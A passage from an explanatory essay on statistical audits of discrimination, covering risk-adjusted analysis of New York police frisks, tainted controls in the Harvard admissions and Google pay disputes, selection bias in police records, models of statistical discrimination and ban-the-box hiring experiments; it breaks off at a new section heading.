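Jung and colleagues tried the method on stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. US police may stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may frisk them (pat down their outer clothing) if they suspect a weapon. The study looks for disparate impact in the decision to frisk someone already stopped. In 2013 a federal court ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the city's stops had violated the Constitution, partly because of racial discrimination, but that case was about disparate treatment.

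Officers had to fill in a form for every stop, recording the time, place, suspected crime and reasons for suspicion, such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements". The risk model was trained on about a million stops from 2008 and 2009, using only those that led to a frisk. Disparities were then measured in about 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011.

Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The 2019 version of the paper reports the gaps as odds ratios. The odds of a frisk are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which is 57/43 for Black people and 44/56 for white people. The odds ratio for Black people compared with white people is therefore about 1.7.

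| Facts held fixed | Black odds relative to white | Hispanic odds relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adding every control removes most of the gap, while adjusting for risk makes it larger than the raw gap. Adjusting for risk widens the gap because the white people in these stops were the most likely to be armed. Their average chance of carrying a weapon, as estimated by the model, was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. If officers had gone by risk alone, they would have frisked white people more often.

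The full set of controls hides the unjustified rule because it includes factors that influenced officers without predicting weapons, such as furtive movements. Officers recorded these movements more often for some racial groups than for others, but they did little to predict whether someone was armed. Holding them fixed treats them as a good reason for a frisk. The controls already excluded hair and eye colour, which almost any auditor would recognise as stand-ins for race, so excluding the obvious proxies was not enough.

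The results also reflect poorly on officers' judgement in general. Even the riskiest people had only about a 10% chance of carrying a weapon, and officers frisked more than 40% of those with the lowest risk. By concentrating on the riskiest people, the police could have found as many weapons with far fewer frisks, and the number of frisks would have fallen most for minorities. Neither the courts nor the paper settles whether disparate-impact law requires this efficiency.

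A single odds ratio can also hide a gap that changes direction with risk. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people at every level of risk, so the direction of those gaps doesn't depend on how the levels are averaged. But officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people at low risk and less often at high risk. Which of these two groups fared worse overall depends on how much weight each risk level gets.

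### A check with known answers

Nobody knows a real pedestrian's true risk, so Jung and colleagues also tested the method on invented pedestrians. In the latest version of the paper, they used the real stops to estimate how each recorded fact other than race affected the chance of a frisk and the chance of finding a weapon. They then randomly altered those estimates to create 100 synthetic populations in which they knew everyone's true risk and race played no part in any frisk decision.

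A racial gap at equal risk usually remained, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, weighed facts in ways that did not match the risk. The method's estimates came very close to the true gaps, with small errors in both directions, despite a deliberate mismatch between the regression, which assumed a straight line, and the simulated decisions, which followed a curve.

In a similar simulation in the 2019 version, the true odds ratios at equal risk were 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. The regression with every control showed roughly equal treatment, which was correct about disparate treatment but badly wrong about disparate impact. Risk-adjusted regression recovered the true ratios almost exactly.

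These simulations show that the arithmetic works when the recorded facts are enough to estimate risk, but they can't show that the facts recorded for the real stops were enough.

### An agreed objective

The method suits frisks unusually well because the law permits them only to protect officers, so finding a weapon is a reasonable measure of success. Few decisions have such a narrow purpose. A university may want applicants who will get good grades, contribute to campus life or become doctors in places that lack them, and each aim would produce a different "risk" and possibly a different disparity.

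The police might object that risk is not all that matters. Officers don't have to frisk everyone they are allowed to frisk, and a busy precinct might reserve frisks for the most suspicious people. Someone could also argue that frisking low-risk people deters crime in dangerous areas. The table therefore includes a row that accounts for location, which covers the police precinct and whether the stop took place in, for example, public housing or the transit system. Accounting for location shrinks the gap for Hispanic people but not for Black people.

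Adjusting for precinct can bring back included-variable bias, because precinct is related to race and the regression cannot use only the part of it that reflects a good policing reason. In the latest version, Jung and colleagues instead sort the 76 precincts into three bands by the racial make-up of the people stopped there, and find broadly similar gaps in each. They advise making exceptions only where somebody has clearly stated a reason for them. That is good advice, but a person still has to judge which reasons are acceptable.

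The method also treats any accurate prediction as a justification, so it can miss statistical discrimination, which US law forbids in many settings as disparate treatment. If membership of a racial group predicted who carried a weapon, a model that included race would raise the risk estimates for that group, and officers who frisked its members more for that reason would appear to have done nothing wrong. In New York, leaving race out of the model hardly changed the risk estimates. Elsewhere, an auditor would need a separate test for disparate treatment.

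### A trustworthy record of outcomes

Whether someone has a weapon is fairly objective, but in hiring and university admissions, good records of the true outcome are often hard to get. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that developers then typically train models on past human evaluations, such as earlier hiring decisions. An audit that used such a model to measure qualifications could count the effects of past prejudice as a lack of merit.

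The frisk data have a different weakness, because officers fill in the forms themselves and can leave stops unrecorded. The NYPD Monitor, appointed by the court after *Floyd*, found no significant racial difference in frisk rates among stops recorded after the court-ordered reforms (*13th Report and Submission Letter*, 2023). After an adjustment for undocumented stops, however, officers appear to have been 8 to 14 percentage points more likely to frisk Black people than white people and others between 2016 and 2019. Jung and colleagues studied earlier years, so these figures can't correct theirs, but they show that missing stops can hide a gap before anyone chooses a control.

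The study also includes only people whom officers had already stopped. The lower weapon rates among the Black and Hispanic people in this group suggest that officers needed less evidence to stop them. The study treats this as only weak evidence, because infra-marginality affects it too and because officers stop people for many reasons besides weapons. Still, a person stopped for no good reason and then not frisked would count in this analysis as treated well.

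### Factors that nobody recorded

Risk-adjusted regression is still subject to omitted-variable bias. An officer may notice that someone gives strange answers or keeps touching a pocket but not write it down. If officers frisk such people more often, and such people are riskier, a model trained on frisked people will overestimate the risk of people with the same recorded traits who weren't frisked.

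In the 2019 version, the authors assumed a hidden yes-or-no factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that could be more common in one racial group than another. The gaps remained under every combination they tried. To check whether tripling was a large enough effect to assume, they deleted 20 recorded reasons for suspicion from a synthetic dataset and reran the analysis. The resulting range easily included the true gaps, and the deletion had hardly changed even the uncorrected estimates. A missing factor biases the estimates substantially only if it is common and related to risk, frisks and race, and few of the deleted reasons met all of these conditions.

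The latest version replaces this with a single number, the average distance between people's estimated risk and their true risk, and calculates the largest and smallest racial gaps compatible with an error of that size. Its example of a severe error is 0.7 percentage points, which is large when the average risk is 1.7%. The citywide result is less sensitive to such error than the results for separate bands of precincts. In the precincts where the people stopped were most heavily non-white, an error of 0.7 points could mean that the true gap has the opposite sign or is about ten times as large as the estimate.

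Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use another method to deal with unseen factors, one that doesn't require knowing what the judges saw. New York City's bail courts assign defendants to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release nearly everyone, so their cases give a good estimate of how often each group would commit misconduct if everyone were released. Arnold and colleagues conclude that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants is disparate impact from the judges' decisions.

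Jung and colleagues object that these methods compare people by what they would go on to do, which no judge can know, rather than by their apparent risk. A judge who applied the same risk threshold to everyone could still detain a larger share of the harmless defendants in one group than in another, if more of them looked risky. Even with perfect data, these methods would then find a disparity in the judge's decisions, while a comparison of people who looked equally risky would not.

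### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

Risk-adjusted regression is meant to address the second part of a three-part legal test. First, the plaintiff must show that a policy harms a group disproportionately. The defendant must then show that the policy has a substantial justification. Even if it does, the plaintiff can win by identifying a workable alternative that does less harm.

Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, the employment statute, in 1991. It is still law, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, closed its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*.

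The change has gone further under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, as many police departments do. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists similar 2026 rules from the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor. Individuals can't sue instead, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that Title VI gives them no right to bring disparate-impact claims. A finding like the one about New York's frisks would therefore be much harder to use in a federal case, unless it also helped to prove intent.

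On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion to the EEOC that would also narrow Title VII. It treats several common requirements, including SAT scores, as presumptively job-related, and limits liability to "irrational or arbitrary" practices with no plausible connection to the job. Plaintiffs would also have to show that an equally effective alternative causes less disparity.

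This standard would make the size of a factor's weight almost irrelevant. The employer who gave diplomas a 40-point advantage when they deserved 10 would probably be safe, because diplomas are plausibly linked to the work. An employer would be at risk only if diplomas predicted nothing, and perhaps not even then if the link sounded reasonable.

The opinion does not bind the courts. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that judges must still follow Supreme Court precedent, which includes *Griggs*. In the summer of 2026, the law firm Epstein Becker Green reported in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that no court had yet considered the opinion's new reading.

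The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. An employer that drops a test because too few Black applicants pass it is taking race into account, which may conflict with that guarantee. The Court avoided the issue in 2009 in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about a promotion exam for firefighters. Justice Scalia warned at the time that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection will be waged sooner or later" (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A ruling that Title VII's disparate impact rule violates equal protection could also threaten the state laws that now matter more, such as those of Illinois and California, which go further than the federal statutes.

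## Controls that the decision-maker produced

The diploma in *Griggs* was a poor control because it had little to do with the work. Other controls measure what a decision should depend on, but the organisation under audit produces them. A performance rating, for example, is usually a good reason to promote someone. But if managers mark women down, an audit that compares men and women with equal ratings will find nothing wrong with the promotions. The rating is then a *tainted variable*, a covariate that partly results from the decision-maker's own discrimination.

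Capping the weight, Ayres's remedy for factors that deserve little of it, doesn't help here, because the weight may be reasonable and the error is in the ratings themselves. Leaving the ratings out would remove the error but also discard whatever they measure correctly.

### Splitting the gap in ratings

Suppose a high staff rating raises any applicant's chance of admission to a college by 50 percentage points. The staff give high ratings to 40% of group A and 20% of group B, but impartial staff would have given them to 30% of group B. The groups are otherwise alike.

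- Whole gap in admissions: 0.5 × 20 = 10 points
- Part due to biased ratings: 0.5 × 10 = 5 points
- Gap between people with the same rating: 0

An auditor who controls for the rating reports no discrimination, and one who leaves it out reports 10 points. The right answer is 5.

In the earlier notation, the raw disparity is *b* + *cd*, where *d* is now the gap in ratings. Let *m* be the gap that impartial staff would have recorded and *t* the gap that bias adds, so that *d* = *m* + *t*. Then

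- Rating held fixed: *b*
- Rating left out: *b* + *cm* + *ct*
- Discrimination at both steps: *b* + *ct*

An estimate that controls for the rating leaves out *ct*, while one that doesn't wrongly includes *cm*, which is ordinary omitted-variable bias. If *m* and *t* have the same sign, the true figure lies between the two estimates. If impartial staff would have rated group B higher than group A, *m* is negative, and even the estimate without the rating is too low.

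### Harvard's personal rating

In 2014 Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes racial preferences, sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard had to hand over data on more than 150,000 domestic applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019. Its admissions officers had scored applicants on academics, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. They also gave each applicant an overall rating, and Harvard allowed them to consider race when doing so.

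The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) heard from two economists, Peter Arcidiacono for the plaintiffs and David Card for Harvard. They disagreed about several modelling choices, above all whether to control for the personal rating.

The raw figures showed no disadvantage for most Asian Americans. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) reports that Harvard admitted 5.13% of typical Asian American applicants and 4.89% of typical white ones, where "typical" excludes recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants with donor connections. The complaint was that Asian Americans had stronger records and so should have been admitted at an even higher rate. Among typical applicants in the top tenth for grades and test scores, Harvard admitted 15.3% of the white applicants and 12.7% of the Asian Americans.

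The personal rating could explain much of this. About 21% of typical white applicants received one of the top two scores, compared with 18% of Asian Americans. Among applicants in the top academic tenth, the figures were 30% and 22%. The rating was also closely associated with admission. Of the typical white applicants Harvard admitted, 84% had a high score, compared with 18% of those it rejected.

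The table gives the estimated effect of being Asian American rather than white on the chance of admission, in percentage points. The first row is from Arcidiacono and colleagues. The second is from the federal appeals court's 2020 opinion in *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard*, and uses a model closer to Card's.

| Applicants included | Personal rating left out | Personal rating held fixed |
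|---|---|---|
| Typical applicants | −1.02 | −0.54 |
| All applicants | −0.34 | −0.08 |

All but the last figure are statistically significant. The rating matters in both rows, but Arcidiacono's model still shows a penalty with the rating included, so it does not explain the whole dispute. Card wanted to keep the special applicants in the model because they make up about 30% of each admitted class. Arcidiacono excluded them because Harvard weighs their academic and other achievements differently, and fewer than 3% of Asian American applicants are among them.

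### The argument for leaving the rating out

Arcidiacono and Card agreed that a study of the effect of race should not control for a rating that race has influenced, so both economists left out the overall rating. Arcidiacono held that race had influenced the personal rating too.

To support it, he modelled the personal rating as an outcome. Typical Asian American applicants had, on average, a 17.8% chance of a high personal rating. The model put their chance at 21.6% if they were treated as white, with grades, test scores, school, neighbourhood and most of Harvard's other ratings held fixed. Alumni interviewers, who unlike most admissions officers had met the applicants, gave high personal scores to about half of each group. Among applicants with similar academic records, racial groups came in the same order on the personal rating as on the overall rating, where officers could openly consider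 race.

Those patterns could still reflect real differences that the data do not record. Arcidiacono and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because Asian Americans were stronger than white applicants on the recorded characteristics that predict a high personal rating. Economists often assume that a group that is stronger on recorded characteristics is also stronger on unrecorded ones. If that is true here, impartial officers would have given Asian Americans higher ratings than white applicants, and the estimate of −1.02 understates the penalty.

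The paper also warns about the precedent. If courts accept a rating like this as a control, any institution can discriminate by inventing a rating and marking down the people it wants to exclude. That is a strong reason for auditing such ratings, but it does not show that Harvard's was biased. (Arcidiacono was the plaintiffs' expert witness and Kinsler a consultant for them, though the plaintiffs did not fund the paper.)

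### The argument for keeping it in

Card's first premise was that the personal rating contains information that mattered to Harvard and appears nowhere else in the data. An essay about overcoming hardship, or a teacher's account of a student's leadership, can affect the rating without changing any other score by much. Adding the rating to Arcidiacono's admissions model gives this premise some support, because the model's pseudo-R² (a measure of fit between 0 and 1) rises from 0.56 to 0.60.

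Card also had to argue that the racial gap in the rating came mostly from outside the admissions office. He pointed to letters of recommendation. Among applicants with the second-highest academic rating, about 43% of white students had very strong recommendations overall, compared with about 37% of Asian Americans. Arcidiacono's model included a score for each letter, but that score may not capture what the recommender wrote about the applicant's character. If both of Card's premises are right, anyone who leaves out the rating is blaming admissions officers for differences that were already in the files.

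Arcidiacono and colleagues reply that their admissions model fits so well that it leaves little room for unobserved factors. This answers only part of the objection, because Card also criticized the separate model of the personal rating. That model fits much less well, and it provides the main evidence that the rating is tainted.

The appeals court also argued that Arcidiacono should treat the academic and personal ratings consistently. Asian Americans received higher academic ratings than his controls predicted, and he attributed this to unrecorded achievements, not favouritism. The court reasoned that the gap in the personal rating could have the same kind of explanation. The online appendix to *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* shows that adding controls shrinks the unexplained racial gaps in the academic rating, as one would expect if still more controls would remove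 them, but widens the gaps in the personal rating. This difference favours Arcidiacono, but his argument still relies on an assumption about essays and letters, which nobody converted into data.

### The courts' answers

The trial court accepted that analysts should generally exclude controls affected by race. It also found that no reasonable set of recorded facts removed the gap in personal ratings, and that Harvard had offered no competing model in which the gap disappeared. The judge wrote that the disparity "has not been fully and satisfactorily explained".

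Even so, the judge ruled for Harvard. She believed admissions officers' testimony that they did not use race in the personal rating. She concluded that most of the gap probably came from recommendations, high-school achievements or real differences in personal qualities, though a slight implicit bias was possible. If teachers' letters were biased, that was beyond Harvard's control. This fits the definition of a tainted variable, which depends on whose conduct is being examined. A biased letter is a tainted variable in an audit of the teacher who wrote it, but not in an audit of a university that reads it in good faith.

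The judge considered both specifications reasonable but preferred the one with the rating because she thought it was more comprehensive. She found the effect too small in either one to show an intent to discriminate. The appeals court agreed in 2020.

The officers' testimony is better evidence about deliberate discrimination than about unconscious bias, which they might not have noticed. The "small" loss of 0.34 percentage points is about 6% of Asian American applicants' average chance of admission, since Harvard admitted only 5% to 6% of them in most of these years. Most applicants had almost no chance of admission whatever their race, which pulls the average effect toward zero. In Arcidiacono's model, the strongest tenth of Asian American applicants lost about 6 points, from a 48% chance to 42%.

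On June 29, 2023, the Supreme Court held that the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Equal Protection Clause, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) summarises. The ruling ended the open use of race as a factor in its own right. The Court did not decide whether the personal rating was biased or which economist had the better model, and it did not need to, because Harvard acknowledged considering race elsewhere.

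Chief Justice Roberts's opinion cited an 11.1% reduction in the number of Asian Americans admitted. That figure comes from a simulation in which Harvard stops considering race altogether, and the Asian American share of the class rises from 24% to 27%. Most of that change comes from ending preferences for Black and Hispanic applicants, which also disadvantaged white applicants. The figure therefore doesn't measure whether Harvard treated Asian Americans worse than white applicants, which was the dispute over the personal rating. The Court left universities free to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, so subjective judgements of character can still depend on essays that discuss race.

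### Job level in pay audits

Employers face the same problem when they check whether they pay men and women equally. They usually compare people at the same job level, because a senior engineer should earn more than a junior one, but they also decide who is senior.

A hypothetical company pays $150,000 at level 3 and $190,000 at level 4. It hires men and women with identical experience but puts 60% of the men and 30% of the women at level 4.

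- Men's average pay: 0.6 × $190,000 + 0.4 × $150,000 = $174,000
- Women's average pay: 0.3 × $190,000 + 0.7 × $150,000 = $162,000

An audit that holds level fixed finds no gap, although women earn $12,000 less on average because of where the company placed them.

In March 2019, Google announced the results of its pay audit for 2018, which compared employees in the same job and at the same level. The company paid $9.7 million in adjustments to 10,677 employees. One large group that the audit flagged as underpaid was male software engineers at level 4. Google said that managers had given women in the same job and at the same level more discretionary money.

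Critics answered that the audit had skipped the disputed step, Google's assignment of new hires to job levels. Kelly Ellis, a former Google engineer, had already sued the company with other women. She said that Google hired her at level 3, the usual level for new graduates, despite her four years of experience. Within weeks, according to her complaint, it hired a man who had graduated the same year she did and put him at level 4.

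Biased levelling might even make men look underpaid. If a company places women at levels that are too low, the women at each level will tend to be more experienced than the men at that level. A manager who notices may pay the women more, and an audit that compares people within levels will then show the men earning less. Google's published figures don't show whether this happened there.

Leaving level out would also be unfair to Google. People at higher levels generally do harder work, and some of the difference in levels may reflect experience or specialist skills. A better test is to compare the starting levels of new hires with similar experience and qualifications. Google said in 2019 that it would review its levelling, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $118 million to settle the lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered about 15,500 women and provided for outside experts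 to examine how Google assigns levels to new hires.

### People who never enter the data

The decision-maker's earlier choices can also distort an audit by determining who is in the data, even when the audit doesn't use those choices as controls. Police records, for instance, include the people officers stopped but not those they saw and ignored.

Suppose officers see 300 Black people and 300 white people. In each group, 100 people do something seriously suspicious and 200 do something trivial. The officers stop everyone who does something seriously suspicious, but only the Black people who do something trivial. They are also twice as likely to use force against a Black person as against a white person who behaved in the same way.

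| | People stopped | Force used | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, serious | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Black, serious | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black, trivial | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| **All white** | **100** | **20** | **20%** |
| **All Black** | **300** | **60** | **20%** |

Officers used force against three times as many Black people as white people, yet the rate of force per stop was the same for both groups. Needless stops of Black people rarely led to force, so counting them lowered the rate for Black people and hid the bias in the serious stops.

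A 2019 study of police use of force by the economist Roland Fryer prompted a dispute about this problem. Fryer found large racial differences in lower-level force, such as pushing people against walls, but none in police shootings in Houston. His main comparisons were among people with a recorded police encounter. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) showed that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to investigate, estimates from such records are biased, even when they are meant to describe only the people officers investigated.

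Their alternative is to make the bias in stops an explicit part of the calculation. They use a number, ρ, for its severity, which one can read as the share of stops of minority civilians that would not have happened if those civilians had been white. In the example, ρ is 200 out of 300, or two-thirds. Without racial bias, only the other third of the stops would have happened, and officers would have used force in 20% of those. The effect of race per recorded stop is therefore

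20% − (1/3 × 20%) ≈ 13 percentage points,

or 40 of the 60 uses of force. With ρ at one-third, the same records would imply 20. With ρ at zero, they would imply none.

The calculation assumes that nobody is stopped because they are white, and that the stops of white people resemble the stops of Black people that would have happened regardless of race. It also requires an estimate of ρ from another source. Knox and colleagues later issued two corrections to their published comparisons, one of them about the values of ρ, so the general argument is safer to rely on than any one figure.

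### When records of stops are enough

Johann Gaebler and colleagues replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) that biased selection does not always make the data unusable. An auditor may want to know only about the later decision, such as whether officers treat similar people differently because of race after stopping them. For that question, they propose a condition called *subset ignorability*. Among stopped people with the same recorded facts, race must not help predict how officers would have treated each person if they had perceived that person as Black, or as white.

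The invented example meets this condition if the records show whether the behaviour was serious. An auditor could then compare only the serious stops and find force in 20% of the white cases and 40% of the Black ones, despite the bias in who was stopped. Gaebler and colleagues show that subset ignorability is a weaker assumption than *sequential ignorability*, which is standard in studies of mediators. They think sequential ignorability is unlikely to hold in studies of discrimination.

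The two sides are partly answering different questions. Comparing serious stops detects the bias in force, but it leaves out the 20 Black people who experienced force in stops that should never have happened. An estimate of the total force caused by racial bias has to include them.

The condition is most plausible where the person making the later decision works from a file that the auditor can read, as a prosecutor often does when deciding on charges. It can fail when an officer decides whether to use force, because the officer sees gestures and hears a tone of voice that no form records, and may also have made the biased stop a minute earlier.

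### Options for the analyst

The easiest improvement is to report the results with and without the suspect control, as the Harvard trial court did. The two estimates are informative together, but they bound the true amount of discrimination only if *m* and *t* have the same sign. If Card's account of the ratings is right, the true amount lies between the two estimates, or equals the estimate with the rating if the officers were entirely unbiased. If Arcidiacono's account is right, the true amount is at least as large as the estimate without the rating.

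An analyst can also assume that some share of the gap in a control is due to bias and calculate the result. If half the difference between Arcidiacono's two estimates came from biased ratings, the total penalty would be about 0.78 points, halfway between 0.54 and 1.02. Readers who prefer a different share can substitute their own, as they can with ρ.

Card tried to correct the control by removing the estimated effect of race from the personal, academic and extracurricular ratings. With the adjusted ratings, his model showed no significant penalty. This approach is right in principle, because subtracting *t* from each affected rating and holding the result fixed would give exactly *b* + *ct*, but the analyst has to know *t*. Arcidiacono and colleagues object that Card predicted the adjusted ratings from facts already in his admissions model, so the ratings added almost nothing and using them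 was close to dropping all three. Asian Americans did well on two of the three.

The most direct approach is to audit the earlier step, treating the rating, the level or the stop as the outcome. Arcidiacono did this for the personal rating, but the result stayed in dispute because the data lacked the applicants' essays and letters. New evidence could narrow that dispute more than another regression would. Harvard could have asked officers to rescore a sample of old files with names and other signs of race removed, then checked whether the racial gap in ratings shrank. Some essays would still have revealed the applicant's race, but the officers would have read what the economists' models left out.

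## What decision-makers do when a fact is withheld

An employer or lender, unlike an auditor, still has to decide about an applicant when a relevant fact is missing, and may resort to statistical discrimination. Economists use a simple model of this to show what changes when the decision-maker learns more or less about each person.

### Guessing from the group average

Edmund Phelps published the model in 1972. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, worked out its implications and disputed some of Phelps's conclusions. An employer wants to know an applicant's true ability but sees only a signal of it, such as a test score, which equals true ability plus random error. The employer also knows the average ability in the applicant's group. If ability and error both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

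estimate = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × group average.

The weight *r* is the score's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability rather than from error. The employer can ignore the group average if *r* is 1, but has nothing else to go on if *r* is 0.

Suppose that ability averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and that one applicant from each group scores 70.

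| Reliability | Estimate for the A | Estimate for the B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 68 | 1 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The employer marks both applicants down because a high score is partly luck, and marks the applicant from group B down further because luck is a more likely explanation for a 70 in a group that averages 50.

On average, the employer is right about both. With *r* at 0.5, the As who score 70 have an average true ability of 65, and the Bs who score 70 average 60. Aigner and Cain therefore deny that this is economic discrimination, which they define as paying a group out of proportion to its average productivity. They argue that paying equal scorers equally would underpay group A.

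The disadvantage falls on individual members of group B. At the same reliability, a member of group A whose true ability is 70 gets an average estimate of 65, while an equally able member of group B gets 60. The gap is 5 points at every level of ability. Aigner and Cain call this inequality "profoundly disturbing", but take some consolation that it shrinks as employers learn more about people.

### What better information leaves in place

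As scores become more reliable, the estimates for equal scorers from the two groups move closer together, but the gap between the groups' average estimates stays at 10 points. Group A's average score is 60, so its average estimate is *r* × 60 + (1 − *r*) × 60, which is 60 for any value of *r*. Group B's average estimate is always 50 for the same reason.

The less reliable the score, the more closely the employer's estimates cluster around the group average. If true ability has a standard deviation of 10 in each group, the estimates have a standard deviation of 10√*r*, or about 7.1 when *r* is 0.5 and 9.5 when it is 0.9. The first two rows of this table show what happens if the employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 70.

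| Reliability and cut-off | As hired | Bs hired | B rate as a share of A rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, cut-off 70 | 7.9% | 0.2% | 3% | 8 |
| 0.9, cut-off 70 | 14.6% | 1.8% | 12% | 13 |
| 0.9, same number of hires as in the first row | 7.5% | 0.6% | 8% | 7 |

Better information makes a member of group B about seven times as likely to get the job as before, and the ratio between the groups' hiring rates improves, but the gap between those rates grows from 8 to 13 percentage points. Someone who compares ratios, as the EEOC does when it treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, would correctly see progress, while someone who subtracts one rate from the other would correctly see the reverse.

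Part of the wider gap comes from extra hiring. With the cut-off fixed at 70, a better test finds more people in both groups who clear it, and most of them are As. Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, instead keep the total number of hires fixed, which suits an employer with a set number of vacancies. In the example, if the groups are the same size, the cut-off then rises to about 73.7, and the gap is slightly smaller than it was at the start. Autor and Scarborough show more generally that when an employer hires fewer than half of each group, a more precise, unbiased signal helps the group with the lower average, though usually not by much.

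A less selective employer would see a bigger change. With a cut-off of 55, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the hiring rate for As from 76% to 70% and raises it for Bs from 24% to 30%, because some weaker As had been hired because of their group's average.

### Hiding criminal records

Many US job applications have a box to tick if the applicant has a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about this on the form. Employers can usually still check later, such as after the first interview in New Jersey or after a conditional job offer in New York City. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) cites a 2021 count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version of the policy, though many of the laws cover only public employers.

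Supporters of ban-the-box laws want people with criminal records to get a fair hearing. Many also expect the laws to reduce racial gaps in employment, because Black men are more likely to have records. But an employer who can't ask about a record can still guess who has one. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016) cites estimates that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. Suppose an employer knows these figures, can see each applicant's race and, for simplicity, applies the 6% to white applicants.

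| Applicant | Estimated chance of a record if the employer can ask | If the employer can't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no record | 0% | 25% |
| Black, record | 100% | 25% |
| White, no record | 0% | 6% |
| White, record | 100% | 6% |

White applicants with records gain the most from the ban, and Black applicants without records lose the most, but the average estimated chance of having a record stays the same for each race. Among Black applicants, for example, the estimate falls by 75 points for a quarter and rises by 25 points for the other three-quarters, so the changes cancel out. If callbacks fall in proportion to the estimated chance of a record, the ban therefore redistributes callbacks within each race without changing the gap between races.

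An employer might instead set a strict limit, rejecting anyone with more than a 20% chance of having a record. Before the ban, this employer would have considered the 75% of Black applicants without a record. After it, the employer would consider no Black applicants, whereas one with a 30% limit would consider all of them. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether Black applicants as a group gain or lose.

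Employers may guess at a withheld fact even though they can find out the truth later. Interviews take time and money, so an employer who expects to reject an applicant after a background check has a reason not to interview them.

### Fifteen thousand fictitious applications

Agan and Starr tested this by sending about 15,000 made-up online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place extended its law to private employers in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name, and randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about records, so the laws did not affect them. By subtracting the changes at those employers, Agan and Starr could separate the effect of the laws from other changes over the same period.

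Employers who asked about criminal records called back 8.4% of applicants with a conviction and 13.6% of those without one. Before the laws, white applicants to these employers received about 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterwards, they received 45% more, which widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. Agan and Starr also gave some applicants a year out of work, or a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma, either of which an employer might take as a sign of time in prison. Neither significantly affected callbacks.

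Title VII forbids employers to guess from race whether an applicant has a criminal record, even if the guess is accurate. Agan and Starr point to a 1978 Supreme Court ruling that an employer could not base pension terms on the well-founded prediction that women live longer than men.

These employers' guesses were probably not accurate either. A conviction reduced the callback rate by 5.2 points. If employers had applied that penalty in proportion to the real 19-point difference in conviction rates, the laws would have widened the racial gap by about 1 point, not 4. This is only a rough check, because the difference in conviction rates may be larger among young men applying for entry-level jobs, and strict limits can magnify a small difference. But it fits the interpretation in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018), which notes that employers in the experiment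 seemed to treat all white applicants as if they had no record, while the callback rate for Black applicants settled between the earlier rates for Black applicants with and without a record.

Shoag and Veuger (2016), in *Banning the Box*, object that none of this shows a loss for Black men as a whole. The experiment gave convictions to Black and white applicants at random, but Black men are more likely to have one and so have more to gain when employers can't ask. Shoag and Veuger recalculated the callback rates to reflect this. They used the shares of men with an arrest by age 23 (49% of Black men and 38% of white men) as a stand-in for convictions and assumed the total number of callbacks stayed the same. The recalculated callback rate for Black men was 9.9% before the laws and 9.8% after.

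The recalculation is rough, but it is close to what the simple model predicts for an employer without a strict limit, and it is compatible with Agan and Starr's result. Black men with records gained about as much as Black men without them lost, and a Black applicant still did much worse than a white applicant with the same history. Whether the laws made hiring less fair depends on which comparison one cares about.

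### Who got jobs

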